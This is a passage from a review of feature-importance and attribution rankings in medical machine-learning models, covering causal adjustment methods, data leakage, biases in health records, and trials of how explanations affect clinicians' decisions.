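In simulations, Michiels and colleagues computed each predictor's true causal effect and compared the resulting ranking with those from attribution methods. For predictors with no causes among the other inputs, their method's rank correlation with the truth was nearly perfect, and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Causal Shapley values, an earlier method that also uses a graph, came close but took hours instead of minutes. The researchers gave the graph-based methods the true equations linking the predictors, which no analyst of hospital data would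 have.

The researchers also analysed blood cells from an earlier study that had been treated with interferon-β, an immune signal. They trained a neural network to recognise treated cells from gene activity and took the graph from a database of known interactions. For regulator genes that respond to the treatment, the new method's enrichment score was two to three times that of integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores for neural networks. The other two methods were better at ranking the genes whose activity changed most. The new method's design partly explains its success, because it moves credit up the graph and the test measured how highly each method ranked regulators. The result is still encouraging, because the researchers identified the responsive regulators with a second gene network, which they inferred from the cells themselves.

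The method tolerated extra arrows in the graph but performed worse when Michiels and colleagues removed or reversed real ones. An unrecorded confounder is harder to handle because its influence is included in the direct score of the predictor it affects. If severity is missing from the data, the dose gets +0.5 per unit, as with ordinary integrated gradients.

Bhasker and colleagues use a causal graph during training instead. They estimate the graph from the data and penalise the absolute gradient times input of any predictor outside a selected set:

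$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}|S_{ij}|\,(1-A_j)$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the score of predictor $j$ for patient $i$, $A_j$ is 1 for selected predictors and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They report that this favours robust predictors with little loss of accuracy. However, the selected set includes predictors that merely share an unmeasured cause with the outcome. Insulin in the kidney simulation is such a predictor, so the penalty could leave its high rank untouched. The aim is a model that also works at other hospitals, and a marker can be reliable without being a cause.

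### Top predictors of teenage substance use

Three related papers from 2026 make it possible to compare a permutation ranking with estimates that adjust for confounding. All use data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which enrolled American children aged 9 and 10. Over about four years, 36.5% of the 11,868 children in the analysis tried alcohol, 5.4% nicotine and 3.4% cannabis.

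Wei, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Dynamic and Baseline Multi-Task Learning for Predicting Substance Use Initiation*, trained one neural network on data from the first visit only and another on data from every visit. The AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.79 for the first network and 0.73 to 0.83 for the second. They ranked the predictors by permutation importance and compared the top ones with those significant in Cox models, which estimate the factor by which a predictor multiplies the hazard. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of predictors on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 15 that share ten have an index of 0.5.

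| Outcome | First-visit network and Cox model | All-visits network and Cox model |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Any substance | 0.18 | 0.47 |

For cannabis, the index for the first-visit network was only 0.03, and rule-breaking behaviour was the only predictor that both networks and the Cox model picked out. The all-visits network may agree better with the Cox models only because both use repeated measurements. Cox models, like the networks, estimate associations, so agreement with them is weak evidence of a cause.

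Marginal structural models come closer to a causal estimate. They weight each person by 1/(the probability of the treatment or exposure that person actually had). Suppose 80 of 100 severely ill patients and 20 of 100 mildly ill ones get a drug. Among the severely ill, 40% die with the drug and 50% without it. Among the mildly ill, 5% die with the drug and 10% without it. The raw death rates are 33% with the drug and 18% without it, so the drug looks harmful. In the weighted data, a treated severe case counts 1.25 times and an untreated one counts 5 times. Severity then no longer predicts treatment, and the death rates are 22.5% with the drug and 30% without it. The weights can be calculated only if severity was recorded, so this method can't remove hidden confounding either.

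In *Time-Varying Environmental and Polygenic Predictors of Substance Use Initiation in Youth*, Wei and Peng (2026) applied such models to the ABCD data, splitting each continuous exposure at its median. For each outcome, 14 or 15 exposures passed their checks for unstable weights, and five or six of these were significant. Four exposures were significant for every outcome. Higher parental monitoring lowered the odds of starting substance use (odds ratios 0.33 to 0.64), while caffeine in the past 24 hours, a tendency not to plan ahead and a liking for new sensations raised them (1.47 to 3.87).

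The four exposures only partly overlap with the permutation rankings. Both impulsivity traits were among the shared predictors of alcohol use, and caffeine was among those for any substance. Rule-breaking, the only shared predictor for cannabis, was not one of the four exposures. Parental monitoring seems to match, since Wei, Zhang and Peng give that name to the predictor that ranked first for alcohol in both networks. But its abbreviation, MACV, is the ABCD code for a scale of Mexican American cultural values, so the match may come from a labelling error.

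The Cox results show how an artefact can rank high. One of the strongest predictors, with a hazard ratio of 2.9 for starting any substance, was the number of unanswered items on a questionnaire about how parents handle emotions. Unanswered items presumably don't cause substance use, and Wei and Peng advise caution because they suspect the number reflects how families filled in the forms.

Wei, Yadlapati and Peng (2026), in *A Machine Learning Based Causal Interface for Time Varying Environmental Predictors*, first used a Granger-style screen to keep the earlier measurements that repeatedly helped to predict later use. They state that this step does not establish causality. They then used double machine learning, in which random forests predict the exposure and the outcome from all the other earlier measurements, and a regression relates the part of each that the forests fail to predict. In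 the drug example with severity recorded, the unpredicted part of the dose is $N$ and the unpredicted part of the risk is $-0.5N$, so the method recovers the true effect of −0.5.

The estimated effects on substance use were small. An increase of one standard deviation in an exposure mostly changed the probability of starting during one interval by between −0.01 and 0.02. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large odds ratios, because an odds ratio of 3.87 raises a 1% chance only to 3.8%. Parental monitoring again appeared protective and had the strongest effect for cannabis. That makes it the best candidate for a real cause, but both methods use data from the same children and can adjust only for what the study measured.

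### The dispute over causal reading

Carriero and colleagues argue that explanation methods describe a model and its data and can't extract causal knowledge from a model that has none. Simpler models have the same problem, because a regression's weights can reflect confounding even when all of them are visible. Carriero and colleagues also object to judging a model by whether its explanations look medically right. In their simulation, the negative sign for age looked wrong, yet the model was accurate for the patients it was meant for.

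Zhao and Hastie are more hopeful. They think a good model together with knowledge of the causal structure can suggest causal hypotheses, which a more careful study should test. Michiels and colleagues similarly present their high-ranking genes as candidates for experiments. The two sides agree that the scores alone are not enough, but differ over how often anyone knows the causal structure well enough. The answer probably depends on the field. Biologists have databases of gene regulation and can test a candidate in the laboratory, while hospital records leave out much of what doctors see when they choose a treatment.

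Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model*, used data from 173,990 operations in South Korea and China to predict deaths before discharge. The AUROC was 0.94 in the Korean data and 0.91 in the Chinese data, and heart rate had the highest average integrated gradients in both. They warn that a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, may get a high attribution because anaesthetists give it to unstable patients rather than because it causes deaths. They consider the scores suitable for checking whether the model uses plausible signals, explaining a high prediction and generating hypotheses, but not for ranking causes or deciding to change a drug.

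Recording more variables would not fully solve the vasopressor problem. Each blood pressure reading during surgery affects the next dose and is affected by the last one. Leaving the readings out of the model confounds the drug's estimated effect, and including them hides part of that effect. Marginal structural models can handle this because they use the readings to calculate weights and leave them out of the outcome model. An attribution from an ordinary predictive model does not separate the readings in this way, and Huang, Xia and colleagues conclude that causal questions need counterfactual or treatment-aware models.

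## What a ranking can tell a clinician

Even if every score measured a true causal effect, the ranking would not put predictors in the order in which they matter to patients. Suppose half of all patients have factor A, which raises a severity score by 0.1, and one patient in 1,000 has factor B, which raises it by 1. Permutation importance under squared loss is twice the squared effect times the variance, which is $p(1-p)$ for a factor with prevalence $p$, so the two scores are

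$$I_A = 2\times 0.1^2\times 0.5\times 0.5 = 0.005, \qquad I_B = 2\times 1^2\times 0.001\times 0.999 = 0.002$$

Factor A ranks higher, although B does ten times as much harm to a patient who has it. B would overtake A only if its effect exceeded 1.58. A doctor treating a patient with B cares about B's effect, which is 1. A health official may care about the total harm, which per 1,000 patients is 50 for A and 1 for B. The ratio of A's permutation score to B's is 2.5 to 1, which matches neither the 1-to-10 ratio of harm per affected patient nor the 50-to-1 ratio of total harm.

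A permutation score also does not show the direction of an effect, and neither it nor an attribution gives an absolute risk. For example, an attribution of +0.69 on the log-odds scale doubles the odds of a disease, which raises a patient's risk from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 67%. The bar in an explanation chart is the same length in both cases, although the risk rises by 1 percentage point in the first and 17 in the second.

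The score also depends on the cohort. In a diabetes clinic every patient has the diagnosis, so shuffling it changes nothing and its score is zero, however much diabetes harms the patients. The score depends just as much on which other predictors are in the model. In the three-predictor model, leaving out $X_2$ and refitting raises the loss by 0.19 if the model has $X_1$, and by 3.61 if it does not. A clinician who compares the rank of waist size in two published models therefore needs to know whether both included body mass index.

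### Traces of care in the record

The decision to order a laboratory test can carry more information than the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured the difference by predicting three-year survival for all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For each of 272 common tests, they picked one result per patient at random and compared models that used the result with models that used only the test's timing: the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. All the models adjusted for age, sex and race.

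The mere presence of a test in the record was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of them, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and for the other 22, which included tests from routine check-ups, they were less likely to die. The timing of a test predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of 174 tests.

Agniel and colleagues found that patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. The patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly sick. The time since the previous test was even more strongly associated with survival, which was 78.9% after a normal count taken less than a day after the previous one and 97.4% after a low count taken at least a year after it.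 Accounting for whether the patient was in hospital reduced the effect of the hour but did not eliminate it.

A high rank for "white blood cell count" can therefore mean that the model uses the count, or that it uses the fact that a worried doctor ordered the test. If the model treats the presence of the test as a warning, a doctor who orders it for a healthy patient, perhaps because of its high rank, will raise that patient's predicted risk. The model may also fail when a hospital changes its routine and starts drawing everyone's blood at 4 am. Masking only the result helps to separate the two signals. Agniel and colleagues want analysts to keep the care signal, since it is real information about a patient's state, and to represent it explicitly in their models.

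The amount of data in a patient's record also reflects how ill the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared the sickest and healthiest groups among 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, as graded on a scale that anaesthetists use. The sickest had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many with medication orders. A study that admits only patients with long records, as Flamholz and colleagues did with their minimum of 32 events, therefore leans towards sicker people. Any ranking that adds up attributions over events gives those people even more weight.

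### Finding leaked information

The best-supported use of a ranking is to help developers catch leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs contain something that nobody could know at the time of the prediction, such as a treatment that follows the diagnosis. Leaked predictors tend to rank very high, so they are easy to find if somebody looks. An AUROC close to 1, like the one in the neonatal jaundice study, is one reason to look, but a model with a modest AUROC can also have leakage.

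In *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction*, Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) used data from PLCO, a large American cancer screening trial. Of its 78,209 women, 518 developed ovarian cancer. In a preliminary analysis, some variables had suspiciously high predictive power. The researchers traced them to events after diagnosis and removed eight, including indicators of death and age at first cancer diagnosis. They then trained models on 414 cases and 414 randomly chosen non-cases. The final model had an AUROC of 0.84 on 208 held-out women, half of them cases.

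The most important predictor in the final model was a ninth variable that seems to have been missed, a personal history of ovarian cancer before a supplementary questionnaire called the SQX. Shuffling it lowered the accuracy by 0.121, so the model misclassified about 25 more of the 208 women. The next predictor scored 0.023. The three results for CA-125, a blood marker that doctors use to look for ovarian cancer, scored between 0.003 and 0.009.

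The National Cancer Institute's *PLCO Supplemental Questionnaire User Guide* reports that the SQX was introduced in 2006, 13 years after the trial began, and that participants completed it a median of nine years after joining. The outcome is a cancer diagnosed at any point in the trial, with data up to 2009, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Ovary Person (ovar_prsn) Data Dictionary* (2024). A woman who joined in 1996, developed ovarian cancer in 2000 and returned the questionnaire in 2006 would therefore count as a case with a "personal history" of the disease, although that history is the same cancer the model is meant to predict. Few women can have had ovarian cancer before joining, because the trial accepted only people who had never had any of the four cancers it studied, according to a copy of its listing on the site Syfrah.

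Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi checked this variable and kept it because it describes the time before the questionnaire, which is not the same as the time before the diagnosis. Anyone with the data can test the suspicion, since the dictionary lists the days from joining to both the diagnosis and the questionnaire. The user guide suggests using a related variable, a history of any cancer before the SQX, to identify participants an analyst may want to exclude.

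The second and third predictors, a woman's age when she filled in the SQX and the time from joining the trial to filling it in, may also leak the outcome. A woman who died before 2006 could not return the form. If the researchers filled such gaps with the median, as they did for other numbers, a decision tree could pick out the women who have exactly the median value. CA-125 may instead rank too low, because the trial offered the test only to the screening group and women in the comparison group have no results to shuffle.

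Even if the model's reported figures are accurate, it would not be a usable screening test. It found 69% of the women with cancer and correctly cleared 84% of those without it. In a balanced sample, 81% of the women it flagged had cancer. But only 0.66% of women in the whole trial had cancer, and with the same error rates, only about 1 in 36 flagged women there would have it. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi acknowledge that their sample does not reflect the real prevalence and ask for validation in a representative one.

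### Simpler models and new hypotheses

A ranking can also help build a model that doctors can read. Yan (2026), in *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models*, describes an example using Scottish data on 220,341 people aged 50 or over, of whom 8,489 had a fall or a related injury within a year. The method trains a random forest for survival data and scores its predictors with SHAP. The scores are then used to suggest which predictors to drop from a Cox model, which need a curve instead of a straight line, and which change one another's effects.

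The method dropped 15 of the 59 candidate predictors: eight classes of medicine and seven diseases. It added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, and let the effects of stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and one type of diuretic vary with age. The performance measure was the C-index, the probability that, of two comparable patients, the one who falls first has the higher predicted risk.

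| Candidate predictors | C-index, ordinary Cox model | C-index, with the advice | Parameters, ordinary | Parameters, with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.715 | 0.719 | 73 | 70 |
| 409 | 0.713 | 0.722 | 423 | 129 |

With 59 predictors the gain is 0.004 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.007), or four more pairs in a thousand in the right order, and a doctor would not notice this difference. The practical benefit is that the clinic needs 44 items of information instead of 59, with no measurable loss. The case for the method is stronger with 409 predictors, where it removed 304. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too close to the average, also improved from 0.846 to 0.952.

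It is unclear how much of this comes from the ranking, because the new model also has curves and interactions that the ordinary one lacks. The result still supports using scores to shorten a list of predictors, if the analyst tests the shorter model on held-out patients, in case the cuts removed a whole group of correlated predictors. The eight dropped classes of medicine may still cause falls, since a low score isn't evidence that a predictor is harmless.

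Researchers also use rankings to propose hypotheses. Ofori-Minta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicogenomic Insights for Progression-Free Survival in Prostate Cancer*, trained three survival models on 20 clinical predictors and 27 genes from 494 patients. The gene MYH6 ranked among the important predictors in all three models. MYH6 is best known for a protein in heart muscle, so a doctor would be unlikely to suspect it. Researchers can now test the association in a laboratory or a second cohort.

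The models also agreed on earlier treatment, current cancer status and tumour recurrence. The last two are very close to the outcome, since recurrence is a form of progression, and they probably account for a good part of the C-index of 0.80 to 0.87. Ofori-Minta and colleagues also filled in missing clinical values before splitting the data and used the outcome to do so, which is another possible leak. They call their results exploratory, and that is good enough for choosing candidates to test in experiments, but a treatment rule needs stronger evidence because a wrong one harms patients.

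### Rankings that look right

Papers on medical models often argue that a ranking must be valid because it agrees with medical knowledge. Such agreement is some evidence of validity. If a model built without medical knowledge ranks age, blood pressure and smoking highest for heart disease, it has probably found a real pattern, whereas a patient's identification number at the top means that something has gone wrong.

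A plausible ranking is weak evidence that a model is sound, because a faulty model can produce one almost as easily. Suppose 90% of sound models have a plausible ranking, and so do 70% of models with a hidden fault. An analyst who starts with even odds that a model is sound should raise that probability to only 56% after seeing a plausible ranking, but lower it to 25% after seeing an implausible one. These percentages are invented, but whenever most faulty models also produce plausible rankings, an implausible ranking is stronger evidence of a fault than a plausible one is of soundness.

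Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi found that the top predictors in their ovarian cancer model fitted known risk factors and that SHAP, permutation importance and the model's built-in scores agreed on them. They took this agreement as support for the model. But the leaked variable was a history of ovarian cancer, which a doctor would expect to see at the top, so comparing the ranking with known risk factors did not expose the leak. The three methods agreed because they scored models trained on the same leaked variable. A long list of accepted risk factors also makes matches easy to find, as in the *C. difficile* study by Cheong and colleagues.

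Clinicians apply the same test to explanations. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, health professionals who treat heart disease looked at SHAP charts and mostly liked them. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to come first and said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another said they did not know what a SHAP value is. A clinician learns nothing new from an explanation that confirms a first guess, and one that contradicts it may be the model's mistake or its most useful finding.

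Ratings by small panels don't show whether an explanation helps clinicians. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports that five clinicians at one hospital found its SHAP explanations understandable and consistent with experience. The paper sensibly treats the rankings as hypotheses and does not take the ratings as evidence of clinical benefit. Researchers have to measure an explanation's effect on decisions to find out whether it helps.

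### Trials with clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), an early large experiment, tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The clinicians judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three from a normal model and three from a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen 226 clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

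| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians were shown this evidence of the fault but mostly did not act on it.

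Later results do not overturn this. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Of the 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, because they led clinicians to accept its mistakes. This count ignores the size of each effect, but it gives no reason to expect a reliable benefit.

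*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one of the better controlled experiments, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map added. Nearly all the benefit came from the prediction, which raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

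Fewer experiments have tested the kind of ranking a model of patient records would produce. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggestion, or that suggestion with the importance of each feature. The suggestion with feature importance influenced their doses no more than the suggestion alone. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanation was did not match how much it had influenced them, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what they prescribe. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 patients, and seeing an AI's dose with an explanation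 brought their doses slightly closer to an expert panel's. The difference was not significant, but eight clinicians are too few to rule out a useful effect.

The wording around a ranking can change how clinicians respond to it. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before operations. They accepted the AI's advice more readily when it came with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation than when it came with the chart alone or no explanation at all. The experiment measured acceptance, which is desirable only when the advice is good.

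Making a model's advice more persuasive can also make physicians more likely to accept it when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered clinical questions with and without a language model. With the model, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer had a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, against 34% without a citation. But physicians resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with a citation, against 92% without one.

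Those four percentages imply a break-even point. Consider only the disagreements in which either the physician or the model is right, and let $q$ be the share in which it is the model. Citations lead to more correct final answers if

$$0.77q + 0.35(1-q) > 0.34q + 0.92(1-q)$$

which holds when $q$ is above 0.57. A citation is not a feature ranking, and the comparison sorts answers by whether they had one, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the calculation shows what an evaluation of any explanation has to report, namely the effect when the model is right, the effect when it is wrong, and how often each happens.

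Experience seems to protect people somewhat from wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which explanations made lay people rely more on the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, in which the least experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts gained nothing significant. So the people whom explanations help most may also be the easiest to mislead.

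Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 studies the researchers wrote the "AI" advice themselves. A doctor who sees a case on a screen cannot re-examine the patient or consult a colleague, and either step could reveal a model's mistake that a chart of important predictors did not.
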